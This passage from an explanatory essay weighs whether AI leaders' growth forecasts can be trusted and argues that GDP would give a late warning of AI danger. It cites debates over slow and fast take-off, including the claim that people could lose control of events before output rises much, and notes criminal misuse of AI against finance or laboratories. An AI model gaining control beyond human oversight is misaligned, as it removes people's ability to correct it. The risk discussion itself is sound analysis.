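All of them gain if others believe them. Amodei, Nadella and Musk need investors to pay for data centres years before the revenue arrives, and Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund that bets on AI. They may still be right, and they see new systems before anyone else does. But building AI gives them no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals, builders and governments change, which growth depends heavily on.

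The deadlines for most of these predictions have not yet passed. Musk's falls between December 2026 and June 2027, and the IMF forecasts American growth of 2.3 percent in both years, so he will almost certainly be wrong. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Six months later, no large software company outside the AI laboratories had reported such a share.

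Aschenbrenner has done better at predicting how much companies would spend, and so far he has been right. He expected AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and five American technology companies had already spent $448 billion on capital equipment of all kinds in 2025, according to figures that Karger and colleagues cite. Spending is much easier to foresee from inside the industry than how much the economy would gain.

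### Danger before GDP shows it

Someone who waits for GDP growth to speed up before taking AI seriously may wait too long. Paul Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 percent a year, so under that definition everyone would get a clear warning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that people could lose control of events before output had risen much.

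The development of nuclear weapons permanently changed the risk of catastrophe, but nobody could have predicted this from the national accounts. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, around 1 percent of one year's American output.

Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones points out that they may make its risks arrive sooner, because a person who wants to cause harm needs to break only one link. An AI that is superhuman only at software would add little to GDP, but a criminal could use it to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

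Korinek's 2026 slides at the Bank of England also put rapid economic growth last among the symptoms of a take-off. It follows, in order, rapid scientific progress in fields other than AI, a fall in the value of cognitive work, and robots that build robots. If Korinek is right about the order, we can infer little from growth of 3 percent about how dangerous AI has become, and growth of 5 percent would be a late sign of large changes.
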